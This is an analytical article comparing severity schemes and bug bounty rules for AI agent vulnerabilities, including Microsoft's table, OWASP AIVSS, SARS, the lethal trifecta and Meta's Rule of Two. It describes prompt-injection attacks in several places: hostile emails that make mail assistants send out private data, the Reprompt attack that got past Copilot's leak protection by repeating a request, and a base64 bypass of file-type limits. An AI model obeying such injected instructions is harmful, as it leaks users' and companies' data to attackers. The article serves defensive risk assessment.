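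It is harder to say whether wide access is "by design" when a customer switched it on. The Windows bar partly addresses this for servers, because its summary of the Important level covers critical scenarios that arise only in non-default setups. By analogy, the assistant with wide access would be Critical if the vendor ships it that way and Important if the customer has to widen the access. The Copilot bounty rules are stricter, listing vulnerabilities "based on user configuration or action" among the issues that typically earn no reward.

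### What the bounty programmes pay for

Bounty rules show which consequences a vendor takes seriously and what proof it wants, though they do not set severity. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, revised in October 2026, covers the consumer versions of Copilot and pays for flaws rated Moderate or higher. It excludes leaked system prompts, harmful content, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker.

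The payments also depend on the consequence. A complete report earns $8,000 for Critical inference manipulation, $12,000 for Critical information disclosure, and $30,000 for Critical code injection. A report that qualifies for several awards gets the highest, so a researcher whose injection leaks data may earn more by reporting it as information disclosure. An incomplete report earns a tenth of the full amount. For inference manipulation, that is a larger cut than a drop from Critical to Important, which halves the payment.

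Google's AI bug bounty programme, which dates from October 2025, appears to exclude prompt injections only when their sole result is content. This reading reconciles two accounts of the programme. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections as out of scope, along with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its maker's content rules. But *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, by Google employees Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, lists data theft and "rogue actions" caused by indirect prompt injection as in scope. Google's own examples of qualifying bugs support this reading. In one, an injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In another, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, an injection summarises all of a victim's email and sends the summary to the attacker, which is very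 close to the attack on the wide mail assistant.

The top category in Google's scheme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data "with a clear security impact" (quoted in TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*). Google pays up to $20,000 for such an attack in a flagship product such as Gemini Apps and up to $15,000 in a standard one such as AI Studio, so the payment reflects the importance of the product as well as the harm.

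Anthropic's rules, like Google's, separate content from security. Its public bounty policy of May 2026 requires a working proof of concept and steps to reproduce the flaw, and puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope. Its separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays researchers who find universal jailbreaks, which reliably make a model break the rules whatever the request. Anthropic treats data theft through an injection as a security flaw. It began treating such attacks as reportable after the researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude to upload a user's private data to Rehberger's own Anthropic account, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

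Anthropic also excludes risks that come from permissions the user has chosen. In one mode, its coding agent Claude Code edits files in the working folder without asking, and other software on the machine may then run those files. Anthropic says this is not a vulnerability in Claude Code because the user who turns the mode on is responsible for it.

The same policy partly addresses Elad Meged's complaint that vendors pay for one bypass after another without fixing the design. Anthropic pays a single bounty when several vulnerabilities share a cause. It is also working on a broader fix for attacks that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and it warns researchers that it will probably close new reports of such attacks as duplicates if the fix will cover them.

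### How often the attack has to work

OpenAI is the only one of the four vendors to publish a minimum success rate for attacks. Its Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts reports of third-party prompt injection when the attacker's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. The attack must work at least 50% of the time.

A threshold like this makes fixes much easier to test. If an attack works once in a hundred attempts, an engineer who sees it fail a hundred times in a row after a patch has learned little, because that would happen 37% of the time without the patch. If the attack works half the time, seven failures in a row are fairly convincing, because they would happen less than 1% of the time without the patch. OpenAI gives a related reason for the quality bonuses in its separate security programme, saying that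 a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker can exploit it (Help Net Security, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

But the threshold is a poor measure of harm. The hostile email in the earlier example succeeds once in a hundred attempts, far below 50%, yet with the wide assistant each attempt costs the company $10,000 on average. Email costs almost nothing to send, so the success rate per message is a poor predictor of whether a determined attacker will get in. The rule better fits an attacker who has only one chance, perhaps because a failed attempt would alert the victim.

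OpenAI also requires a report to describe a design or implementation problem that the company can address through clear steps, because the programme does not reward "requests for general product improvements", according to the rules quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Model manipulation has no complete fix, so a report that shows only that the model obeys hostile text may fail this condition. A report that identifies a tool the agent should not have had is easier to act on, since OpenAI can remove the tool or require approval before the agent uses it.

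The public may never see a rating for a flaw that earned a bounty. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid researchers for reporting flaws in AI agents and then said little about them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*.

### Russell's Copilot reports

In January 2026 the cybersecurity engineer John Russell and Microsoft disagreed publicly about whether he had found any vulnerabilities in Copilot. He had reported four issues, including prompt injection that exposed the system prompt, as TecnetOne describes, and running commands in Copilot's sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it. He had also bypassed Copilot's file-type limits by encoding a forbidden file in base64, which represents any file as plain text. Microsoft closed the cases, saying they "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities",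 as quoted by HackingPassion.

Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026), a Japanese account of the dispute, includes a statement of Microsoft's reasons. Microsoft said a report can be out of scope because the attacker crosses no security boundary, the effects stay within the attacker's own environment, or the information revealed is not sensitive enough. Another researcher agreed with Russell that the file upload bypass was a vulnerability, but others called it an ordinary failure to check input and thought reporting individual cases was the wrong way to get it fixed. Mynavi News relays the conclusion that the two sides defined vulnerabilities differently, since the researchers considered a risk sufficient while Microsoft required a clear breach of a boundary.

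Microsoft's decision is consistent with its own table, at least for the system prompt, which the table excludes by name. Other vendors and databases are less strict. For example, the OpsTree REMS chat assistant has an entry in the public vulnerability record for this kind of leak.

The remaining reports are harder to judge, and the Windows bug bar has precedents for both sides. For apps that run inside a restricted container, Microsoft lists running code *outside* the container as an Important flaw, which suggests that running commands only inside Copilot's sandbox is a minor one. But the Windows bar also rates "breaking or bypassing any security feature provided" as Important, without requiring proof of what the attacker does next. Russell's bypass would qualify under that rule if the limit on file types is a security feature, but not if the limit only keeps out files that Copilot cannot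 process.

Another attack on Copilot, made public the same month, shows both the sense in Microsoft's approach and its main weakness. In Reprompt, the victim clicks a genuine Microsoft link that has an instruction hidden in the address. Copilot then fetches more instructions from the attacker's server and sends back personal information, even after the victim closes the chat. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) attributes the attack to the same cause as other prompt injections, the inability to tell instructions from data. Microsoft fixed this flaw after researchers at the security company Varonis reported it and showed how an attacker could take another person's data. Microsoft saw no comparable consequence in Russell's reports.

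The weakness of this position is that a rating based on demonstrated harm can rise sharply because somebody found a use for a flaw, even though the product hasn't changed. The Varonis researchers behind Reprompt got past Copilot's protection against data leaks by telling Copilot to do everything twice, since the protection applied only to the first request. A researcher who had noticed that gap earlier, while testing their own account, could have shown that the protection failed but not how the failure would hurt anyone else, and Microsoft might reasonably have closed the report. Yet the same gap became one step in a method for taking other people's data, and on Microsoft's table a theft that needs one click is rated Important.

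A vendor with limited staff may find this tradeoff acceptable. Thousands of people can get a chatbot to misbehave in their own session, and engineers who investigated every case would have less time for attacks that harm others. A customer deciding how much access to give an agent has more reason to worry about gaps nobody has exploited yet.

### The mail assistant on Microsoft's table

The wide mail assistant is Critical because an outsider's email makes it send out the salary spreadsheet without any employee clicking anything. The narrow assistant is Important if a researcher shows that a user who approves a draft can unknowingly send private messages to the attacker. It isn't Critical because the user has to approve the draft.

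The two configurations differ in what the assistant can read and in whether it needs approval. A third version, which reads only the mailbox but sends mail without approval, separates these effects. In the CVSS column, it has the same exploitability values and Low integrity loss as the wide assistant, but the damage stays within the mailbox and the confidentiality loss is Low.

| What the assistant can read | How it sends mail | Microsoft's AI table | CVSS 3.1 |
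|---|---|---|---|
| All company files | Unprompted | Critical | 9.3, Critical |
| One mailbox | Unprompted | Critical | 6.5, Medium |
| One mailbox | After approval | Important | 4.3, Medium |

Removing the agent's access to the company's files lowers the CVSS score by 2.8 points but does not change Microsoft's rating. This is because the attacker can still take another user's data without a click, and one person's mail and everybody's salaries have the same rating in the table. Only the approval step changes the rating. A company that used this table to decide what to restrict would have a good reason to add approvals but almost no reason to reduce what the agent can read.

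Restrictions on testing may explain why the table is so coarse. ITPro notes that OpenAI requires the victims in any test to be the researcher's own test accounts, and Anthropic tells researchers to exploit a flaw no further than they need to prove it exists. Under these rules, researchers can demonstrate that data passes from one user to another, but not how much a real company would lose, since that depends on which files the company has connected.

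The narrow assistant's rating also depends on how far the researcher gets. If the hidden paragraph only makes the assistant write a strange draft, and the researcher never gets private text into it, the attack falls in the row for influencing output. If a more persistent researcher tested the same assistant with the same permissions and got a password reset message into the draft, the flaw would be rated Important. It still might not earn a bounty, because Microsoft's Copilot rules exclude attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions", and a user who reads a draft before approving it has, in effect, clicked through a decision dialog.

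## Position three: add the agent's capabilities to the score

Microsoft's table does not account for how much the mail assistant can read. AIVSS, a scoring system from OWASP, is meant to reflect such differences. An assessor starts from a flaw's CVSS score and raises it for what the agent can do, such as acting without approval or using powerful tools. The latest version, 0.8, came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

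OWASP argues that an agent's capabilities multiply the effect of a flaw. In conventional software, the application's permissions set a fixed limit on the damage. An agent can also plan, choose tools and remember, so it can combine several flaws to pursue a goal and turn text into actions on other systems. OWASP's example is an SQL injection that scores 8.0. OWASP considers this flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor. In the agent, it thinks the flaw's rating should rise from High to Critical.

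An agent's permissions limit the damage too, so the argument is about how much of the permitted damage an attacker can cause with little effort. CVSS captures this poorly. If an attacker reads the whole database, CVSS rates the loss of confidentiality as High in both of OWASP's cases, even if one attacker has to search the records by hand and the other has an agent to do it. CVSS also has no base metric for how long an effect lasts, although an instruction planted in an agent's long-term memory can affect every later session.

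### Ten factors and a formula

The assessor scores each of ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means the capability is present but limited. The last column shows OWASP's scores for one of its worked cases, goal and instruction manipulation.

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 0.5 |
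| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad, high-authority tools, such as control of a cloud account | 0 |
| Language | Accepts only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts directly drive tools and planning | 1 |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Acts on broad signals from its environment | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | High variance and weak safeguards | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable decisions | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
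| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | One fixed account | Takes on new roles while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |

The formula is

AIVSS = (B + (10 − B) × F/10 × T) × M

B is the base score, which must come from CVSS 4.0, and F is the sum of the ten factors. The agent's capabilities can raise the score by at most 10 − B, and the factors determine how much of that increase applies.

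T, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. OWASP sets the default at 0.97 because an attack on an agent is often just text, which anyone can copy without compiling code. M, the mitigation factor, is 1 for weak or missing defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for defences the assessor has shown to work.

In the worked case, an attacker talks to a long-running online assistant and uses prompt injection to gradually shift its goal, until it gives inaccurate answers without setting off any monitoring. OWASP gives this a CVSS base score of 2.1, which is Low. That is 7.9 points below the maximum of 10, and the factors add up to 6.5, so the increase is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0. With no mitigation, the final score is 7.1, which is High.

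That result depends on a generous score for self-modification. OWASP gives the assistant a full point because it updates its own goal during the conversation. The rubric reserves a full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that can update only its prompts or settings gets half a point. With half a point, the factor sum would be 6.0 and the final score would be 6.7, or Medium.

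### A missing condition does not cancel the score

If either the chance of manipulation or the harm from access is close to zero, expected harm is too. But AIVSS adds its factors together, so a zero on one factor doesn't cancel the others. If the base score in the worked case stays at 2.1 and only autonomy and tools change, the score is 6.7 when both are zero, meaning that the assistant has at most read-only tools and a person approves whatever it does. The score is 8.2 when both are at their maximum. The two factors that best describe an agent's access therefore change the score by only 1.5 points.

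Rearranging the formula helps explain this. If k stands for F/10 × T, then before mitigation

AIVSS = B × (1 − k) + 10 × k

This is a weighted average of the base score and the number 10. In the worked case k is about 0.63, so the base score has a weight of 37% and the constant 10 has a weight of 63%. A flaw with no impact, and therefore a base score of zero, would still come out at about 6.3. Nobody would normally score such a flaw, but the example shows that about 6.3 points don't depend on what the attacker achieves.

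Several factors also apply to nearly every agent built on a language model, since such agents take plain-language instructions, vary in their output and are hard to audit. These properties may well justify caution about agents in general, but they do little to distinguish an agent with dangerous access from one without it.

The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, but its lowest value is 0.67 because OWASP believes no defence can remove all of the risk that agents add. A company that cuts its agent's permissions to almost nothing can therefore reduce the score by at most a third through this factor. Strong mitigation also caps every score at 6.7, so no flaw can be rated above Medium.

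### The same access can count twice

The test with autonomy and tools is somewhat unfair to AIVSS because it holds the base score fixed. An assistant that gains access to files and email gives an attacker more to steal, so an assessor should also raise the CVSS impact values. OWASP likewise tells assessors to rate the impact on subsequent systems by everything the compromised agent can reach through its tools, its connections to other agents and the tasks it delegates.

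In OWASP's tool misuse case, an attacker types hostile instructions into an agent that can reach a company's internal development systems. The CVSS base score is 9.4 and the AIVSS score is 9.9, compared with 2.1 and 7.1 for the assistant without tools. Access raises the score mainly through CVSS, and AIVSS shrinks the difference between the two cases from 7.3 points to 2.8.

If access has already raised the base score, however, adding points for tools counts the same access twice. In the tool misuse case, the impact on subsequent systems is rated High because the agent is connected to internal development systems. OWASP then adds a full point for tools, because the agent can use internal code generation tools, and another for multi-agent interaction, because it is connected to agents in the development pipeline.

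The overlap barely affects that score. One full factor adds 0.097 × (10 − B) at the default threat value, where B is the base score. That is only 0.06 points at a base score of 9.4, but 0.4 at 5.8 and nearly 0.8 at 2.1, so double counting distorts lower scores most. An assessor could avoid double counting by calculating the base score as though the agent had no tools, but the result would no longer be the CVSS score a vendor publishes. Microsoft's score for EchoLeak, for example, already includes the loss of everything Copilot could read.

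The tools factor also measures how much access an agent has, not whether the access is excessive. A deployment agent that needs control of a cloud account gets a full point, and so does an invoice summariser that has the same control by mistake. This is reasonable for severity, since an attacker gains the same thing from both, but it is less useful to a company that wants to know which permissions to remove. OWASP recognises this difference in its separate list of risks for language model applications. The 2026 edition ranks "excessive agency" third and defines it as more functionality, permissions or autonomy than necessary, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

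### Ten worked cases, all High or Critical

OWASP scores one example for each of its ten core risks. An earlier version of AIVSS, from 2025, scored similar examples with a different formula, which multiplied the average of the CVSS score and the factor sum by the threat value.

| Worked case | CVSS 4.0 base | Factor sum | AIVSS 0.8 | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
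| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 8.7 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 7.6 |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 7.1 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.7 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

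CVSS rates three of these cases Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS 0.8 rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP tells readers to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a security team with all ten flaws could use AIVSS to sort them into only two groups.

High scores aren't surprising here, because OWASP chose the ten as the core risks of agents and the examples assume weak or missing mitigation. Other flaws may well score lower. But AIVSS hardly changes the order of findings in these examples, although OWASP says it can reshuffle them significantly. Cascading failures overtake identity impersonation, supply chain and access control tie after rounding, and the two cases that both started at 9.4 end up a tenth of a point apart. Otherwise the order is the same as under CVSS.

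The older formula did change the order, but sometimes in the wrong direction for a system meant to account for amplification. It could lower a score just because the agent had few special capabilities. For example, the supply chain case, in which a compromised library takes over the host machine, fell from 9.3 to 5.0. Version 0.8 improves on this by keeping the score from falling below the base score unless there is some mitigation.

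The factor scores themselves changed sharply between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 OWASP gave the supply chain case a factor sum of 1.0, on the grounds that the agent was only the victim of an ordinary software attack. In 2026 it gave a near-identical scenario 6.5. For goal manipulation, the vector stayed the same, but persistence, opacity and self-modification each rose from zero to a full point. In between, the project replaced the goal-driven planning factor with one for language and tightened its definitions, but those changes cannot easily explain such large differences. If the system's own designers can score so differently from one year to the next, two companies scoring the same agent could differ at least as much.

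Researchers outside the project have had to make up their own rules. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) applied AIVSS to 48 threats against the Agent Payments Protocol, which lets agents buy things for people. It gave points for non-determinism only when a decision by the model helped the attack succeed, and for self-modification only when an agent could change its own code, prompt, settings, model configuration or policy while running. Under the first rule, OWASP could not have given the backdoored library in its supply chain case a full point for non-determinism, because that attack happens in ordinary code.

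*Beyond the Mandate* came out in August, five months after AIVSS version 0.8, but used version 0.5 and its averaging formula. One threat it covers, an attack that reuses a payment authorisation, has a CVSS base score of 8.9. With a single agent, the factor sum is 4.0 and the AIVSS score is 6.3. If several agents can reuse the authorisation at the same time, one more factor applies and the score rises to 6.7. With the same factor sums, the version 0.8 formula gives 9.3 and 9.4. The threat is therefore High on CVSS, Medium on AIVSS 0.5 and Critical on AIVSS 0.8, so an AIVSS score is hard to interpret without its version number.

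### Whose interaction counts

Some of OWASP's base scores also seem wrong, because they misapply the user interaction metric. The right value is None if the attack needs no human user "other than the attacker," according to *User Interaction*, a copy of the CVSS 4.0 values kept by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports.

Three of OWASP's ten vectors use the value Active, which makes a flaw look harder to exploit:

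- In the identity impersonation case, the attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive. The executive has to respond, so Active is correct.
- In the goal manipulation case, OWASP gives as its reason that "the attacker must engage in a dialogue". The only person interacting is the attacker, so the value should be None.
- In the tool misuse case, the attacker submits the hostile instructions. The OWASP text from 2025 gives this as the reason for Active, and version 0.8 keeps the same vector. This value should also be None.

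Correcting that one value raises the CVSS 4.0 base score for goal manipulation from 2.1 to 6.3. The AIVSS score rises from 7.1 to 8.6, but only 2.3 of those 8.6 points come from the agent's capabilities. OWASP uses this case as its main example of a trivial flaw that becomes serious because of the agent around it, but with the metric applied correctly, the flaw by itself is already in the upper part of the Medium band.

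For tool misuse, the corrected base score is 10.0. The agent's capabilities then add nothing, since the score has no room left to rise.

The 2025 text did warn about this. It said that for goal manipulation, assessors could adjust the user interaction value because hostile text can arrive in reference material, and the complexity value because very basic manipulation sometimes works. Version 0.8 leaves out both notes from its explanation of the case.

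The impersonation case has a different problem because its factors describe the attacker's deepfake agent. The chief executive's company cannot reduce that agent's autonomy or remove its tools, so it cannot use the high factor sum to decide what to fix.

### OWASP's own cautions

OWASP says that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same amount of harm as the step from 9 to 10. OWASP therefore tells users not to average scores across findings, and to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as the same result. It also warns that AIVSS and CVSS scores are not directly comparable, although both use the same four bands.

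This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula, which is a weighted average. If the distances between scores have no fixed meaning, it is unclear why a factor sum of 6.5 should move a flaw 63% of the way from its base score to 10. CVSS 4.0 avoids some of this difficulty because experts ranked combinations of metrics directly. OWASP has no comparable ranking for its ten factors, which it weights equally.

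It also describes the lowest mitigation value, 0.67, as provisional and set by agreement within the project, and plans to adjust it once companies report how well their defences work. Alongside the scores, it is drafting a decision-tree method based on SSVC that yields an action instead of a number.

When the increase from an agent's capabilities is much larger than a flaw's base score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent by reducing its autonomy, limiting its tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. It says that patching the flaw alone will do little to reduce the AIVSS score. Taken literally, this claim follows from the formula rather than from evidence, because a patch that removes a flaw leaves nothing to score. But the advice is sound for flaws that depend on prompt injection, which has no complete patch.

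Following OWASP's advice lowers the scores only modestly. In the goal manipulation case, removing all autonomy lowers the score from 7.1 to 6.7, and removing the long-term memory as well lowers it to 5.9. OWASP also recommends reducing the assistant's tools, but it already scores the tools factor at zero.

### SkillVetBench and its separate scores

*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the agent-specific score separate from CVSS. It rates skills, which are packages of instructions, and sometimes code, that people download to give an agent new abilities. A skill may be badly designed or deliberately written to attack whoever installs it. The paper's Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) has five dimensions, each scored from 0 to 3.

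| Dimension | Weight | Scores 0 | Scores 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fidelity risk | 2 | Fixed instructions with no free text | User text goes straight into the instructions |
| Data gravity | 1.5 | Public data | Health records, private keys or payment details |
| Action irreversibility | 1.5 | Only reads | Deletes data, sends messages or makes payments |
| Blast radius | 2 | One user's own resources | Outside systems and third parties |
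| Chain amplification | 2 | No added danger from other skills | Other skills turn it into a route for theft or lasting control |

SARS divides the weighted sum by 2.7 to give a score from 0 to 10. Instruction fidelity risk roughly corresponds to how easily an attacker can manipulate the agent, and the other four dimensions describe what happens next. Like AIVSS, SARS adds these together, so a skill that scores zero for instruction fidelity risk and 3 for everything else gets 7.8, or High. That rating is easier to defend for a skill than for an ordinary agent, because the author of a malicious skill can write the harmful instructions directly instead of having to manipulate the agent. A skill that anyone can hijack but that can do no damage scores 2.2, or Low.

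Hossain and colleagues also tried to limit double counting by giving data gravity and action irreversibility lower weights, because both tend to rise and fall with the CVSS impact metrics. Blast radius has the full weight, even though a companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), bases its measure of how far harm spreads on CVSS's concept of damage to subsequent systems. The researchers chose the weights rather than fitting them to data, but they report that equal weights hardly change the results for the profiles they checked.

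A language model scores each skill by reading its instructions, scripts, settings and tool definitions without running them. It returns the five SARS values, a CVSS 4.0 vector and a verdict of benign, suspicious or malicious. Ordinary software calculates the CVSS score from the vector. The prompt fixes two CVSS values, network access and low complexity, for every skill, so the model cannot record that an attack is complex or needs local access. The CVSS scores therefore differ somewhat from those a human analyst would have produced.

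The researchers kept the results separate because they consider the disagreements informative. They argue that CVSS has no metric for how easily someone can hijack a skill's instructions or for the danger of combining skills. In their labelled set of 78 malicious and 22 harmless skills, those that exposed data averaged 1.8 on CVSS and those with supply chain problems averaged 2.3. Both scores are Low, yet the model classified these skills as suspicious. Their average SARS values work out to about 5.1 for each group, which is Medium.

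Based on the published averages, SARS is higher than CVSS for all seven categories of malicious skill, but a team would work through them in almost the same order using either score. SARS calculated from those averages ranges from 5.1 to 6.6, while the CVSS averages range from 1.8 to 4.5. Memory poisoning ranks first on both, followed by command injection, privilege abuse, prompt injection and unsafe file operations. The remaining two categories swap places, but their SARS values differ by only 0.02.

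An individual skill can instead score lower on SARS than on CVSS. For example, `windows-control`, which lets an agent operate a Windows desktop, gets 8.0 (High) on SARS and 10.0 (Critical) on CVSS. In the same evaluation, the model gave it only 1 out of 3 for blast radius, meaning that the harm stays within a bounded group, but rated every impact on subsequent systems High. These judgements are hard to reconcile.

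The pattern also appears across the public leaderboard, which had 1,299 evaluations in May 2026. CVSS rated 164 skills High or Critical, while SARS rated only 48 that high. Hossain and colleagues explain that a skill reaches those bands in SARS only when several dimensions are high together, whereas a serious impact can be enough in CVSS. A score that accounts for an agent's capabilities therefore doesn't have to be more severe than CVSS, although AIVSS nearly always is.

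The `windows-control` evaluation also checks whether the skill's access fits its stated purpose, which neither score covers. The skill failed the model's check because it advertises basic desktop control but can read sensitive information in any window. The marketplace that distributes the skill was more lenient, calling it suspicious rather than malicious. It noted in its review that the skill gets only the access the logged-in user already has. That is true of many agents with over-provisioned access, and it gives little protection to a user whose account can open everything.

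All these results depend heavily on the choice of model. When four models reviewed the labelled set, the share of skills they flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95%, and the average SARS score ranged from 1.7 to 5.6. The researchers recommend combining several models. They also report that their system missed no malicious skills and raised no false alarms on that set, but they list its precision as 0.96, which would be 1 if there were no false alarms. They acknowledge that a malicious author could write text into a skill to manipulate the model that reviews it.

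### The mail assistant on both scores

AIVSS needs a version 4.0 base score, so an analyst cannot start from the mail assistant's earlier scores. For simplicity, suppose the analyst counts only stolen data and treats the mailbox and file store as part of the assistant. The loss is High if the assistant can read all the company's files and Low if it can read only one mailbox. The approval step counts as active user interaction.

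Scoring the AIVSS factors requires some judgement. All three configurations get two points for taking plain-language instructions and varying in their output, and another 1.5 for limited context, opacity and memory. Sending mail unprompted adds one point for autonomy. The tools factor adds a full point if the assistant can access the company's files and half a point if it can access only a single mailbox. For SARS, the table treats the assistant as if it were a skill.

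| What the assistant can read | How it sends mail | CVSS 4.0 base | AIVSS 0.8 | SARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All company files | Unprompted | 8.7, High | 9.4, Critical | 8.0, High |
| One mailbox | Unprompted | 6.9, Medium | 8.4, High | 6.5, Medium |
| One mailbox | After approval | 5.1, Medium | 7.0, High | 4.6, Medium |

All three scores reflect the loss of access to the company's files, which Microsoft's table does not. But the CVSS score already reflects it without the added factors, and AIVSS narrows the gap between the first and last rows from 3.6 points to 2.4.

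The narrow assistant's High rating is also fragile. If the assessor scores it 0 for context instead of 0.5, the overall score falls to 6.8, or Medium. If the assessor counts the user's approval as a partial mitigation, the overall score falls to 5.8. The same approval step would then have lowered the score three times, through user interaction, autonomy and mitigation.

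## Position four: assume manipulation succeeds and rate the access

Supporters of the fourth position assume that an attacker will eventually manipulate the model, and they judge an agent by what the attacker could then do with it. They start from the deployment, whereas CVSS, Microsoft's table and AIVSS all start from a flaw that somebody has found.

If the chance of manipulation is set to one, the estimate of expected harm depends only on the agent's access. A hostile email then costs the owner of the mail assistant with wide access $1,000,000 and the owner of the one with narrow access $10,000. The assumption is a planning rule, like an architect's assumption that a building will someday catch fire, and doesn't imply that every hostile email succeeds.

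The argument for the rule is that nobody knows how to patch the model. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by having the component check what the requester is allowed to do. That check fails with a model, which cannot reliably tell who made a request. David C, writing for the UK's NCSC, described this kind of deputy as "inherently confusable". David C wrote that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" (quoted in The Record) and that organisations have to manage it through how they design, build and operate the system.

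### Willison's lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the best-known test of this kind. According to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
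- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

The test is pass or fail. It rates an agent with all three as unsafe whether the agent can read one mailbox or a whole company's files. Willison advises people who connect their own tools to avoid the combination entirely.

Willison defines the third item broadly. It includes any tool that can make a web request, even one that only loads an image, and any link that the agent shows to a user who might click it. Vendors have usually fixed these attacks by closing such a channel, which stops the theft even though the model still follows the attacker's instructions. They cannot do this for customers who combine tools from different suppliers. A single tool can also provide all three items. A connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public bug reports written by strangers, open private code, and publish proposed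 changes containing that code.

Willison distrusts products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, and calls that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security. Against sixty independent attempts, such a filter has about a 95% chance of letting at least one through.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) credits the trifecta as an inspiration and also lists three properties, so the two lists are easy to confuse. Meta's second and third properties are broader than the trifecta's.

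| | Willison | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| Access | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Effect | Communicates externally | Communicates externally or changes state |
| An agent with all three | Avoid | Allow only with supervision |

Every agent with Willison's three properties also has Meta's three, but the reverse isn't true. Suppose an agent reads messages from visitors and can switch off a building's heating, but holds no private data and can't contact the outside world. It passes Willison's test because there is nothing to steal, but fails Meta's because a stranger's message could make it change the state of a sensitive system.

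Meta is more lenient, allowing an agent to have all three properties if a person approves its actions or some other reliable check validates them. The limit of two properties applies per session, meaning one continuous context that the model works from. An agent could browse the web and then open internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

Meta illustrates the rule with an assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam email containing instructions to forward the user's inbox to an attacker. The developer can remove any one of the three properties. Email-Bot could process mail only from trusted senders, or run in a test environment with no real data. It could also read all mail but send new messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. This last design is close to the narrow mail assistant.

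Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe". An agent with no private data can still do damage by following a stranger's instructions, for example to post abuse on a public site. Meta has since relabelled the diagram. Meta meant the Rule of Two only to prevent the worst consequences of prompt injection, and lists excessive privileges among the problems it does not solve. An agent that reads every file in a company when it needs only one folder can satisfy the rule, provided it cannot act on what it reads.

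### One hundred agents in the AI Risk Quadrant

Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, applied the trifecta to 100 commercial and public agents, from coding tools to voice assistants. They scored each agent on three dimensions:

- **Attack surface:** how easily an attacker can compromise the agent, from 1 to 10
- **Blast radius:** how much damage a compromised agent can cause, from 1 to 10
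- **Defence controls:** how well its protections limit that damage, from 0 to 15

They found the trifecta in 98 of the 100 agents. The exceptions were one general assistant and one data engineering agent. The count is somewhat uncertain because the assessment's definition of the third property varies. In one place it is taking outbound action, and in another it is executing tools, which an agent could do without sending anything out.

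The second headline finding is that public evidence supported only 17% of the points awarded for defences. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* described the other 83% as lacking independent verification. Neelou explained in that article that the test was whether the evidence came from public sources rather than confidential vendor documents. A vendor's own published code can qualify, so "publicly checkable" describes the 17% better than "independently verified". The figure also does not mean that 83% of defences fail. Under the scoring rules in Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, a control that only the vendor has documented can still earn two points out of three.

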